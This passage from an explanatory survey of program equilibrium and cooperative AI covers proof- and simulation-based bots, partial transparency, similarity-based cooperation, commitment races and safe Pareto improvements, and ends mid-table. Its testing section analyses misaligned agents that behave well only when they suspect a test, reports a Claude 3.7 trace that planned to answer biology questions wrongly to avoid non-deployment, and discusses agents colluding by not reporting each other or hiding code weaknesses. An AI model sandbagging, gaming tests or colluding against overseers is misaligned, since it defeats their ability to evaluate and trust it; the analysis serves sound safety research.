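Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by having each program act as if it were partway through a repeated game. The program draws random numbers until one is below ε, and the number of earlier draws determines how many rounds have supposedly been played. In the first round, it makes an opening move. In later rounds, it works out what every program would have done in each earlier round and responds to that history. It simulates an earlier round by running the programs with the first part of the random sequence removed. Each simulation is therefore closer to the first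 round than the program that ran it, so the process ends. The expected running time is infinite if the programs repeat the same simulations, but manageable if they store the results.

The payoffs these programs can achieve depend on whether they share a source of random numbers. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for programs that do, covering every feasible payoff above the levels that others can enforce. This includes payoffs that require a shared coin toss, such as 1.5 each in the left-or-right game.

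Without shared random numbers, some of these equilibria disappear. In one example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if all cooperate. A pirate who defects can take 14. The other two can stop this only if both hire a lawyer, and then everyone gets 9.

Suppose the first pirate's program defects three quarters of the time, based on a random number that stays the same throughout any one program's simulations. The other two programs each use their own random numbers, so each detects a defection three quarters of the time, but one may detect it when the other does not, or when the first pirate does not actually defect. As a result, often only one of them hires a lawyer. The first pirate gets 10.75 on average, so cooperation is not an equilibrium. If the others respond by defecting instead of hiring lawyers, the first pirate still gets about 10.66.

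This problem doesn't arise when each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects, one from each player's action. For such games, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem even without shared random numbers. The Prisoner's Dilemma used here is such a game, since cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3.

Another example is a three-player game in which two players can each gain 5 by defecting. The first to defect loses 3 if the other detects it and stops cooperating, and 3 more if the third player detects it and imposes a fine. Each detects a defection with probability at least 1 − ε, so the expected loss is at least 6(1 − ε). If ε is at most 1/6, this loss is at least 5 and defecting brings no net gain on average.

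Cooper and colleagues also prove that in games such as the pirates', simulation-based programs need shared random numbers to reach every payoff in Tennenholtz's folk theorem. They leave open exactly which payoffs are possible without them.

### Settling DupocBot against CupodBot

CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") is DupocBot with the two actions swapped, so it cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Critch, Dennis and Russell listed what happens when the two programs meet as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues solved it for a specific proof system based on ordinary arithmetic.

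Their system treats the two actions symmetrically, so swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns DupocBot into CupodBot and vice versa. When the two play each other, CupodBot must therefore do the opposite of what DupocBot does, so exactly one of them cooperates. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets −1, whatever the limit on proof length.

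Duclaux and colleagues also correct an example from the 2022 work, a program that defects if it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". Critch, Dennis and Russell thought this program would cooperate with CooperateBot, but it defects against every opponent if its limit is large enough. If the program found a proof, it would defect, and the statement would be true because the program did not cooperate. So if the statement is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem the program can prove it.

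Such arguments are easy to get wrong by hand, so Duclaux and colleagues wrote theirs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The work took about two months and produced about 159,000 lines of code. The researchers designed the definitions and main statements, and agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. To confirm that the theorems mean what the researchers intend, a reader needs to check only ten basic definitions.

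### Which programs survive

Duclaux and colleagues then worked out what happens when any two of the following eight programs meet.

| Program | Rule |
|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | Always cooperates |
| **DefectBot** | Always defects |
| **TitForTatBot** | Cooperates if the opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot |
| **DBot** | Defects if the opponent would cooperate with DefectBot |
| **OBot** | Cooperates if the opponent would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
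| **EBot** | Cooperates if the opponent would defect against DefectBot and would cooperate with either CooperateBot or EBot |
| **DupocBot** | Cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate |
| **CupodBot** | Defects if it can prove that the opponent will defect |

With these Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, the equilibria fall into three groups. Players may choose a program at random, so an equilibrium can be a mixture of programs. The last column shows how many of 1,000 simulated populations reached each group. Each population started with random shares of the eight programs, and programs that earned more than average became more common.

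| Group | Example | Probability that both cooperate | Payoff to each player | Populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full cooperation** | Only DupocBot | 1 | 2 | 1,000 |
| **Partial cooperation** | 1/2 CooperateBot, 1/3 OBot, 1/6 EBot | 11/18 | 1.5 | 0 |
| **No cooperation** | Only DefectBot | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In 955 of the populations, DupocBot, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot all survived. They always cooperate with one another, so each earns 2 whatever its share. But full cooperation is stable only if DupocBot's share is at least 1/9. CooperateBot's share cannot exceed 2/3, because DefectBot earns 3 against it and would average more than 2 above that share. There can also be at most two TitForTatBots for every DupocBot, because OBot earns 3 against TitForTatBot, 2 against CooperateBot and 0 against DupocBot. So if CooperateBot has its maximum share of 2/3, DupocBot needs at least a third of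 the remaining 1/3, or 1/9 of the population.

These simulations partly address the objection that there are too many equilibria, because they show which ones a changing population might reach. But the result depends on which programs are available. When Duclaux and colleagues added two more programs, including one that cooperates with everyone except DupocBot, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation. Most of the rest were still at mutual defection at the end of a very long simulation.

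Full cooperation is also not always desirable. Duclaux and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI agents that are supposed to check one another's work. If such agents cooperate by not reporting each other, they are colluding against the people who rely on them.

### The cost of proofs

Duclaux and colleagues could not determine the outcome of every pairing, including DupocBot against DBot. DBot defects only against programs that would cooperate with DefectBot. DupocBot would not, so DBot cooperates with it. But to cooperate in return, DupocBot must first prove that its own search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates would fail. Showing that no such proof of up to k symbols exists may itself take more than k symbols, and nobody knows whether a short enough proof exists. If one does, the two programs cooperate; otherwise, DupocBot defects and exploits DBot.

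The pairing of DupocBot with EBot raises the same problem. The results in the table assume that no short enough proof exists. If one does, two more groups of partly cooperative equilibria appear, and 95.9% of populations reach full cooperation. In a larger set of twelve programs, 9 of the 78 pairings remain undecided. Whether a PrudentBot with a limited search would cooperate with DupocBot, or even with a copy of itself, also depends on whether a short enough proof exists.

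The search would be far too slow to run, even in the pairings that are settled, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. For two DupocBots, the theorem also doesn't specify how large k must be. Duclaux and colleagues proved what the programs would do without running the searches. Simulation takes much less computation. Practical agents might also exchange proofs instead of searching for them, since checking a proof is usually much quicker than finding one.

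### Programs written by language models

Most AI agents are large neural networks, whose behaviour depends on numerical weights instead of readable source code. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, point out that rearranging a network's internal units changes the file but not the behaviour, so two networks can look completely different and behave identically. According to Cooper and colleagues, it may also be difficult or impossible to prove what a large network will do. They see this as a reason to prefer simulation, which requires only that one agent can run the other.

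Exact matching could still work for principals who use the same commercial model, since attestation can show that two agents run identical software. But the agents' prompts would also have to be identical, and they would differ if, for example, each contained its principal's highest acceptable price.

Another solution is to have a language model write an ordinary program that chooses the agent's actions. The agent's strategy would then be readable even though the model is not. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether language models could understand such programs. They gave twelve models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

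OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and replaced informative names of strategies. It was right 84% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a random string. Most of the other models did much better when told to reason step by step. Mistral Small, for instance, improved from 40% to 80% on the original code. Strategies that involved chance were harder to predict. Current models are much better at programming, so these scores probably understate what agents can now do. But an error rate of 12% would matter for a program that cooperates only when it predicts that its opponent will cooperate.

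Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had Kimi K2, an open-weight Chinese model, write programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, players move around a grid collecting coins, and a player loses 2 points when the opponent takes a coin of that player's colour. Each program played ten rounds and could read the opponent's code. The model then saw that code and the results, and wrote a new program. It did this ten times in each run.

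Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, while others were also told either to avoid deception or to use it where it helped. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents more often but didn't do substantially better than those opponents. In simulated populations, the agents told only to maximise their payoff took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of non-deceptive agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive agents.

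This is only weak evidence that language models can reach the equilibria Tennenholtz described. The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first version and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and settled on strategies like tit for tat, which can support cooperation in a repeated game even when players can't read each other's code. A one-shot game would have been a better test of whether reading code makes cooperation possible.

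Lin and colleagues instead had o4-mini read the other player's program, write a program in response and revise it after seeing errors and scores. In three games where both players always receive the same payoff, the programs reached the best outcome after at most one revision. In one of these games, each player gets 11 if both choose the best action, but if only one does, each gets either −30 or 0, depending on the other player's action.

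The model was less reliable in a game where two players have to move across a grid and pick up food together. Its average score varied widely and fell in later revisions, so Lin and colleagues kept the programs from the revision with the highest score. The players in these games had identical payoffs and therefore no reason to defect, so the games tested coordination but not commitment. The finished programs did not read each other; only the model that wrote them had seen the other player's code.

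## What agents can learn about one another: partial transparency, similarity and testing

Agents can rarely read each other's full code. One agent may be able to question another without seeing how it works inside, or may know only which company built it. Whether the agents can still cooperate depends on what they can learn from this limited information.

### Acting on a belief about the other program

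Duclaux and colleagues model partial transparency by giving each program a belief about its opponent, instead of the opponent's code. A belief assigns a probability to every program in a fixed library, and a rule called a transparency map determines which belief each opponent produces. Transparency is full if the belief always gives probability 1 to the opponent's actual program. If every opponent produces the same belief, the belief contains no information about the opponent, and choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the original game.

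Programs such as DupocBot then need a rule for acting under uncertainty. Each program adds up the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total is at least α, its caution level. Suppose a version of DupocBot assigns probability 0.6 to its opponent being DupocBot, 0.3 to TitForTatBot and 0.1 to DefectBot. It would cooperate with DupocBot and TitForTatBot, so the total is 0.9. It therefore cooperates if its caution level is 0.8, but defects if the level is 0.95. If the opponent turns out to be DefectBot, the less cautious version gets −1, an outcome the original DupocBot could never have.

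### Changes that the other side cannot see

Suppose two cooperating agents each know only which company built the other. One principal could replace its agent with an uncooperative one from the same company. The other agent would have the same information as before and keep cooperating, so that principal's payoff would rise from 2 to 3.

A player has undetectable deviations if a switch like this is always possible. This means that for any program the player might submit, any belief that program might receive, and any action, another program produces the same belief in the opponent as the original would, and takes that action when it receives the specified belief.

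Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the pure program equilibria lead to exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. An equilibrium is pure if no player chooses at random.

1. Take a pure program equilibrium in which the programs play a₁ and a₂. Let x be player 1's best response to a₂ in the original game.
2. Player 1 could submit a program that looks the same to player 2's program but plays x on the belief player 1's program now receives.
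3. After this switch, player 2's program receives the same belief, so it still plays a₂. Player 2's program has not changed, so player 1's new program receives the expected belief and plays x.
4. The switch cannot be profitable, because the original pair was an equilibrium. Therefore a₁ is also a best response to a₂.
5. The same argument applies to player 2, so a₁ and a₂ form a Nash equilibrium.

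Conversely, the players can reach any pure Nash equilibrium by submitting programs that ignore their input and play the equilibrium actions. Neither player can then influence the other's action, so neither gains by switching programs.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation fails even if only one player has undetectable deviations, so making only one of the two agents transparent is not enough. By steps 1 to 4, the player with undetectable deviations must defect in any pure equilibrium. The other player then defects too, because it would get −1 by cooperating and can guarantee itself 0.

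### How much transparency cooperation needs

Duclaux and colleagues studied cases between these extremes, using the eight programs from their earlier analysis to measure how much information cooperation requires. They generated beliefs about the opponent's program in two ways. With behavioural signals, two programs are close if they act alike against most of the library, and with syntactic signals, they are close if a few edits would turn one program's code into the other's. In both cases, programs closer to the opponent's actual program get more probability.

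The transparency level is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes on average. With eight equally likely programs, a signal that always narrowed them to four would have a level of 1/3, since it takes three halvings to get from eight programs to one. The researchers combined 101 transparency levels with nine caution levels, found the equilibria for each combination and simulated populations in which successful programs spread. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

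| Caution level | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| **0.6** | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| **0.7** | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| **0.8** | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| **0.9** | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| **1** | 1 | 1 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. With behavioural signals and a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation becomes an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations settled on mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they cycled and cooperated about a fifth of the time. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency.

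The kind of information matters as well as the amount. Syntactic signals support cooperation at lower transparency when programs are not very cautious, but behavioural signals do better at caution levels of 0.8 and 0.9.

These thresholds apply only to this small library and assume that no short enough proof exists in DupocBot's undecided pairings with DBot and EBot. If such proofs exist, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold. At the higher caution levels, cooperative equilibria also appear in separate ranges of low transparency. A developer who wants to stop AI agents from covering for each other therefore can't assume that giving them less information always helps.

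### Cooperating with similar agents

Agents may need only one number about each other to cooperate. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies pairs of agents that see a noisy measure of how differently they make the decision at hand. Suppose each principal chooses a threshold θ, and its agent cooperates if the difference it sees is at most θ. Each agent sees |θ₁ − θ₂| plus a random amount between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent.

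If both principals choose a threshold of 1, the difference never exceeds 1, so both agents cooperate and each principal gets 2. Suppose the first principal lowers its threshold to 0.8 to defect more often. The thresholds now differ by 0.2, so its agent cooperates only if the random amount is at most 0.6, which happens 60% of the time. The other agent cooperates 80% of the time. The first principal's average payoff is 3 × 0.8 − 0.6 = 1.8, which is less than the 2 it got before. Raising the threshold above 1 would also lower its payoff, because the agents would again be less similar.

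Any other shared threshold between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium too. If both principals choose 0.3, their agents cooperate 30% of the time and each principal gets 0.6, but neither gains by changing its threshold alone. Thresholds of 0 or less lead to mutual defection, which is also an equilibrium.

With a suitable measure of difference, even one with only two values, this approach can support every outcome that gives each player at least its security level, just as full transparency can. But such a measure can be contrived, for instance by counting two quite different programs as similar. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues therefore require the measure to treat the players symmetrically, show the least difference between copies and reveal little about very different programs. In symmetric games where each action has separate effects on the two players, such as this Prisoner's Dilemma, the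 best equilibrium then gives both players the same payoff. If one principal were getting less, it could do better by copying the other's program. This partly answers the objection that program equilibrium permits almost any outcome.

Learning systems do not easily find these equilibria. The researchers trained pairs of neural networks to adjust repeatedly to each other in a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma. All 26 runs that started from random networks ended close to mutual defection. Cooperating only with similar agents benefits an agent only if the other agent already does much the same. When the researchers first trained each network to do well against both copies of itself and random opponents, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff was a little more than halfway from the payoff for mutual defection to the payoff for mutual cooperation.

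### Two principals with the same model

Two principals may use the same commercial model as their agent, which can seem to make cooperation easy. The argument is that copies behave alike, that they know this, and that each should therefore cooperate.

Agents that run on the same model don't always behave alike. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues note in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) that exact copies need the same model, numerical precision, surrounding software and prompt. Two principals will usually write different prompts, so their agents usually won't be exact copies. Even exact copies can choose differently by chance. If each independently cooperates half the time, they will make the same choice only half the time. Models from different companies, however, can behave alike because their training data overlap.

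Agents may also be wrong about how similar they are. Kundu and colleagues asked language models to rate their similarity to another model after reading its answers and reasoning. The models gave high ratings even for very hard exam questions on which their answers often differed. Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, cooperated more after seeing a high similarity score even when they were told that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Someone could exploit such an agent by giving it a made-up score.

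The philosophical dispute about the two self-driving cars is over the third claim. Causal decision theory, the standard view, favours defecting. Evidential decision theory, the opposing view, recommends the action an agent would be most pleased to learn it had chosen, which here is cooperating. Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, also recommends cooperating, because it treats the two choices as the output of one computation.

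Defenders of cooperation can point out that copies who follow their advice earn more. A causal theorist can reply that those agents were lucky to have cooperative copies, and that each would have earned 3 by defecting while the other still cooperated. The evidential theorist thinks this comparison is irrelevant because an agent that defects should never expect its copy to cooperate. They agree about the payoffs but disagree about whether an agent should hold its copy's choice fixed when comparing its own options.

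Kundu and colleagues define an equilibrium that covers the range between the two views, without trying to settle the dispute. Suppose an agent that considers changing its strategy expects a similar agent to make the same change with probability b and otherwise to keep its current strategy. If both are defecting, switching to cooperation has an expected payoff of 2b − (1 − b) = 3b − 1, which is positive if b is above 1/3. If both are cooperating, switching to defection has an expected payoff of 3(1 − b), which is less than 2 under the same condition. With these payoffs, full cooperation is the only equilibrium of this kind when b is above 1/3, and mutual defection is the only one when b is below it. At b = 0, the definition is that of a symmetric Nash equilibrium.

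Similarity guarantees less in larger groups. Kundu and colleagues prove a limit on how far each player's equilibrium payoff in a symmetric n-player game can fall below the best it could get if everyone acted alike. The limit is a fraction 1 − bⁿ⁻¹ of the player's payoff range. If b is 0.95, that is 5% of the range for two players but about 40% for eleven.

The researchers also told nine language models how similar they were to their opponent in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Six always defected at a similarity score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, with full cooperation starting at a score between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when the score was 80%, and it never cooperated at higher scores. GPT-4o chose fairly randomly at every score. The models that cooperated usually explained their choice as the best way to maximise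 their own payoff and seldom mentioned the total payoff. Developers can't assume that two copies of a model will cooperate, because that depends on the model.

Like the carmaker, a principal does not have to settle this dispute. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues point out that the principal is in an ordinary strategic situation and can ask how the other agent will respond to the program it sends. But suppose two principals use the same model, which cooperates with copies of itself, and each agent can see only the name of the other's model. Either principal could instruct its agent to defect without the other agent noticing, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium between the principals. It can be an equilibrium if the agents compare everything that affects the decision, including their prompts.

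### Paying to simulate the other player

An agent that can run a copy of another agent may be able to predict what that agent will do. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) treats running the copy as an extra move, for which the player gives up some payoff. In the paper's main example, Alice can entrust $100,000 to an AI system from a company called Bobble. If the system cooperates, Alice and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it defects, Bobble takes all $150,000, including Alice's savings. Without simulation, Alice keeps her money in the bank because she expects Bobble to defect.

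Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the system before deciding, and the system cannot detect the simulation or react to it. Bobble cannot cooperate all the time in equilibrium, because Alice would then stop paying for simulations, and Bobble would start to defect. Let d be the probability that Bobble defects. In thousands of dollars, Alice expects 25(1 − d) − 100d if she invests without simulating. If she simulates first and invests only if the system cooperates, she expects 25(1 − d) − 7. These are equal when d is 7%.

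Bobble always gets $25,000 by cooperating, because Alice then invests whether or not she simulates it. It gets $150,000 by defecting, but only if Alice trusts it without simulating. In this equilibrium, Alice simulates 5/6 of the time, which makes Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. The equilibrium without trust also remains.

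Alice would still simulate 5/6 of the time if the cost fell to $1,000, because that rate keeps Bobble indifferent. Bobble would defect only 1% of the time, and Alice would gain $23,750. This equilibrium exists as long as simulation costs no more than $20,000.

The researchers prove that in a broad class of trust games, simulation allows equilibria that are better for both players. In other games, it can hurt the player who simulates. The following game is an example, with the row player's payoff listed first.

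| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, left is dominant for the column player, so the row player chooses bottom and gets 2. If the row player is certain to simulate the column player, the column player can choose right, knowing that the row player will respond with top. Simulation lets the column player commit to right, which raises its payoff from 1 to 2 and lowers the row player's from 2 to 1. Simulation can even hurt both players when cooperation depends on keeping the simulated player's plans private.

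### Agents that cannot tell a test from real use

Bobble's system could not tell whether Alice was simulating it. Game theorists say such an agent has imperfect recall, meaning that it lacks information it had earlier. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) explain that the concept applies to AI agents because the copy in real use generally does not know what happened to the copy in the test.

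*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies a principal who cannot punish a possibly misaligned AI system or restrict its options. The principal can still test the system and hide whether a task is real or a test. Testing can then screen out a misaligned system or discipline one that passes.

Suppose an agent faces n tests, and the principal deploys it only if it behaves well in all of them. Being deployed is worth v to the agent, and misconduct in real use is worth a further b. It can't tell tests from real use or remember earlier tasks, so it must misbehave with the same probability p each time. Its expected payoff is

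(1 − p)ⁿ(v + pb),

which is the chance of passing every test times the value of being deployed. Setting the derivative to zero gives

p = (b − nv)/((n + 1)b).

This is positive only if b is greater than nv. Otherwise, the agent never misbehaves. The table shows what happens when v is 1 and b is 50.

| Tests | Probability of misconduct each time | Chance of passing every test | Chance of passing and then misbehaving |
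|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **1** | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| **10** | 0.073 | 0.47 | 0.034 |
| **25** | 0.019 | 0.62 | 0.012 |
| **50** | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With 10 tests, the principal catches the agent about half the time, but with 50 it never does, because the agent always behaves. Passing 50 tests therefore shows only that the agent has no reason to misbehave while it might be in a test, not that it is aligned.

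An agent that values deployment only for the chance to misbehave has v = 0, so no number of tests deters it completely. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) considers such an agent facing 1,000 tests and then 10,000 real tasks. The agent misbehaves about once in 1,000 tasks, so it has a 37% chance of passing the tests. If it passes, it misbehaves about 10 times in real use.

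The principal could badly misjudge the risk by assuming that a misaligned agent doesn't adapt. Suppose half of all agents are misaligned and the principal thinks misaligned agents misbehave 1% of the time. It would conclude that an agent that passed 1,000 tests had less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of being misaligned. If misaligned agents instead choose their best strategy, the chance is about 27%.

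The dispute about copies also matters here, because the agent's choice in one test is tied to its choices in the others. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues compare a causal equilibrium, where the agent considers changing one choice at a time, with an evidential one, where it considers changing all the choices it can't tell apart. The best strategy is an equilibrium in both senses, so testing can also get a causal reasoner to behave well. But with two or more tests, always misbehaving is a causal equilibrium too, because an agent that expects to fail another test anyway gains nothing by passing this one.

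### When an agent can recognise tests

If the agent can recognise every test, it behaves well in all of them and misbehaves in real use, so its payoff is v + b however many tests there are. In Duclaux and colleagues' terms, an agent tested on a fixed list of inputs has undetectable deviations on every other input.

AI systems sometimes suspect that they are being tested. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues reproduce reasoning in which Claude 3.7, an older Anthropic model, planned to answer some biology questions wrongly because a high score would prevent its deployment. It then suspected that its ethics were being tested, and answered correctly.

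Partial recognition can be almost as damaging, depending on where the clues appear. Suppose the agent recognises 99% of tests but never recognises real use. Only the remaining 1% of tests can deter it, so the largest b that 1,000 tests can deter falls from 1,000v to 10v, though adding tests still raises this limit. Now suppose the agent never recognises a test but recognises 1% of real tasks. It can pass every test by misbehaving only when it is certain that a task is real. It would then misbehave about 100 times in 10,000 real tasks, and extra tests would not reduce this number.

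An untested kind of task can also make an agent behave better in tests. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) model agents that face several kinds of task and may behave well in one because they hope to misbehave in another. In the example with 10 tests, suppose deployment also includes an untested task in which misconduct is worth another 50. Deployment is then worth at least 51 to the agent even if it behaves well in the tested task. Since 50 is less than 10 × 51, the agent never misbehaves in the tested task, so it passes every test, but once deployed it always misbehaves in the untested one.

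Testing also depends on the principal recognising misconduct. An agent that can do harm without the principal noticing, for example by hiding a weakness in the code it writes, can do so in both tests and real use. Honest mistakes can also be taken for misconduct. If a well-meaning agent makes an error that looks like misconduct once in 1,000 tasks, it has only a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests. The misaligned agent with v = 0 has the same chance, so the principal cannot use the result to tell which of the two it has.

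## Competing commitments and how to make conflict less costly

Two agents can make incompatible commitments even when they can read each other's mandates. Suppose they are dividing 100 between their principals, and each demands either 60 or 40. Each gets what it demands unless both demand 60, in which case both get 0. If both demand 40, the remaining 20 is wasted.

| | Demand 60 | Demand 40 |
|---|---|---|
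| **Demand 60** | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
| **Demand 40** | 40, 60 | 40, 40 |

There are two pure equilibria, in which one agent demands 60 and the other 40. The agent that gets 60 would drop to 40 by switching, and the agent that gets 40 would drop to 0. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each agent demands 60 a third of the time. If the other agent demands 60 with probability p, demanding 60 brings 60(1 − p) on average and demanding 40 always brings 40, so the two are equal when p is 1/3. In this equilibrium the agents clash one time in nine, and each gets 40 on average.

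The game leaves open which equilibrium the agents will play, but a commitment can settle it. If one agent visibly locks in a demand of 60, the other's best response is 40. If both lock in 60 before either sees the other's commitment, both get 0.

### Commitment races

Suppose an agent can either commit now to demanding 60 or wait. If it waits, it expects 40, whether it gives way to the other agent's commitment or plays the mixed equilibrium. If it commits now, it gets 60, unless the other agent commits at the same moment, in which case it gets 0. So committing is better if the agent thinks the chance of a simultaneous commitment is below 1/3. If both agents think so, both commit and get 0.

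Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that racing to commit could lead to disastrous conflicts between advanced AI systems. The outcome of such a race depends on how much each agent has learned about the other when it commits, which may not match the order in which they commit. An agent that discovers its rival has committed to taking 60 out of 100 has to settle for 40, so it can be better off not looking. Agents would do better as a group if they all thought carefully before committing, but each has a reason to commit before it has thought for long. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each decide early on to punish anyone who makes unfair demands. They define fairness slightly differently, so when they meet years later, each regards the other as a bully and they fight.

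One objection is that people rarely make ruinous threats or carry them out. Kokotajlo replies that people can't make lifelong commitments at will, whereas an AI system might only need to alter its code to make one. AI systems may also be harder to retaliate against and have less reason to protect their reputations. He is not certain that the problem is serious. His argument concerns agents that consider only future consequences, and which therefore give in to a credible threat even if the other side made it purely to exploit them.

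### Why readable programs can still clash

The program folk theorem shows that good outcomes can be equilibria when programs read each other, but the principals still have to choose the same equilibrium. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which they fail to do so, which can be adapted to the demand game. Suppose a firm program always demands 60, while a flexible program demands 40 if it reads that the other program is firm, and 60 otherwise. A principal who expects a flexible opponent should send a firm program and collect 60. If both principals expect a flexible opponent, both send firm programs and get 0. This is called a subjective equilibrium, because each principal made the best choice given its beliefs, even though those beliefs were wrong. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements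 in open-source bargaining* points out that transparency may even make matters worse, since it makes aggressive commitments more credible and so more attractive.

An agent could instead commit to 60 but promise to drop to 40 if the other agent has made the same commitment. This may not help, because a rival that can see the agent will back down has a reason to make a demand it can't revoke, as the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, explains in a 2026 research agenda. In the demand game, the agents get 40 each if both commitments are revocable and 0 each if both are irrevocable. If only one is irrevocable, the agent that made it gets 60 and the other gets 40. These are the payoffs of the original game, so the agents face the same problem when they choose which kind of commitment to make.

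A waiting period before commitments become binding would help agents that clash only because neither knew what the other was doing. But if both can withdraw until the deadline, each will want the other to withdraw, and they are playing the demand game again. A rule that cancels the later of two incompatible commitments would prevent the clash, but it would reward the agent that registers first, so agents would still hurry to commit.

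A 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argued that a superintelligent AI could resist this pressure by making its own commitment before simulating its rival. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposed solution might stop slightly incompatible commitments from escalating into disaster.

### Contracts that respond to other contracts

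Some commitments cover much more than a single demand. A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and can act for a player exactly as written. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) models a contract as a way for a player to remove some of its own future moves. If only one player has a contract, this is an ordinary Stackelberg commitment. If both have one and the first contract can depend on the second, the first player can commit to a response to everything the other might do.

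The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how much this adds. A player who commits to a single action can do no better than defect and get 0. Suppose instead that the player commits by contract to cooperate with probability 0.34 if the other player's contract binds that player to cooperate, and to defect otherwise. The other player expects 3 × 0.34 − 1 = 0.02 from cooperating and 0 from defecting, so it cooperates. The first player then expects 3 − 0.34 = 2.66, nearly all of the gain.

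A player can also use a contract to threaten mutual harm. In one of Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach's examples, the first player commits to an infinitely bad result for both players unless the second accepts a loss of 1. Being able to commit first is never a disadvantage in their model, because a player can always deploy an empty contract. They also show that a computer can find the equilibrium quickly when there are two contracts and players can see all earlier moves. With no limit on the number of contracts, the problem is probably intractable for large games, so agents may be unable to work out their best response.

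*Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) shows how such a contract can take away nearly all of a seller's revenue. Suppose three bidders value an item at $60, $80 and $100 and know one another's values. Two identical items are for sale, and each winner pays its own bid. Normally the two highest bidders offer just over $60 each, and the seller gets about $120.

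Now the $100 bidder deploys a contract that bids 2 cents if the other two commit to bidding 1 cent, and just over $60 if they don't. If they comply, the $100 bidder gets an item for 2 cents and the others have an equal chance of winning the second item. The $80 bidder then expects to gain about $40, compared with $20 in the normal auction, and the $60 bidder expects to gain about $30 instead of nothing. Both therefore comply, and the seller gets 3 cents in total.

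The attack fails if the bidders' values are too far apart. If the lowest value were $30, the $80 bidder would gain $50 in the normal auction and would refuse the lottery. In larger auctions, the leader can win over a few bidders with very high values by promising them free items too. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that if bidders draw their values uniformly at random from a range, the attack almost always works in large auctions with up to 53% more bidders than items. It also works in second-price auctions and in Ethereum's system for setting transaction fees. But the attack can itself start a commitment race, because bidders gain more by leading than by following. The $80 bidder, for instance, would gain about $80 as leader.

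### Safe Pareto improvements

Principals who can't prevent clashes may still be able to make them less harmful. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives the example of two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each lets a commission decide whether to send its army to claim the land, and a war would give each country a payoff of −3. The governments could instead tell their commissions to send only a political leader, and to treat a clash between leaders as if it were a war. The commissions then face the same decision as before, but a clash gives each country 1 instead of −3.

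A safe Pareto improvement is a change that leaves every principal at least as well off however the agents would have played. In the demand game, the principals could agree to carry out a smaller deal worth 10 to each if their agents clash, while still instructing the agents to treat a clash as worth 0.

| Outcome | Probability in the mixed equilibrium | Agents' payoffs | Principals' payoffs |
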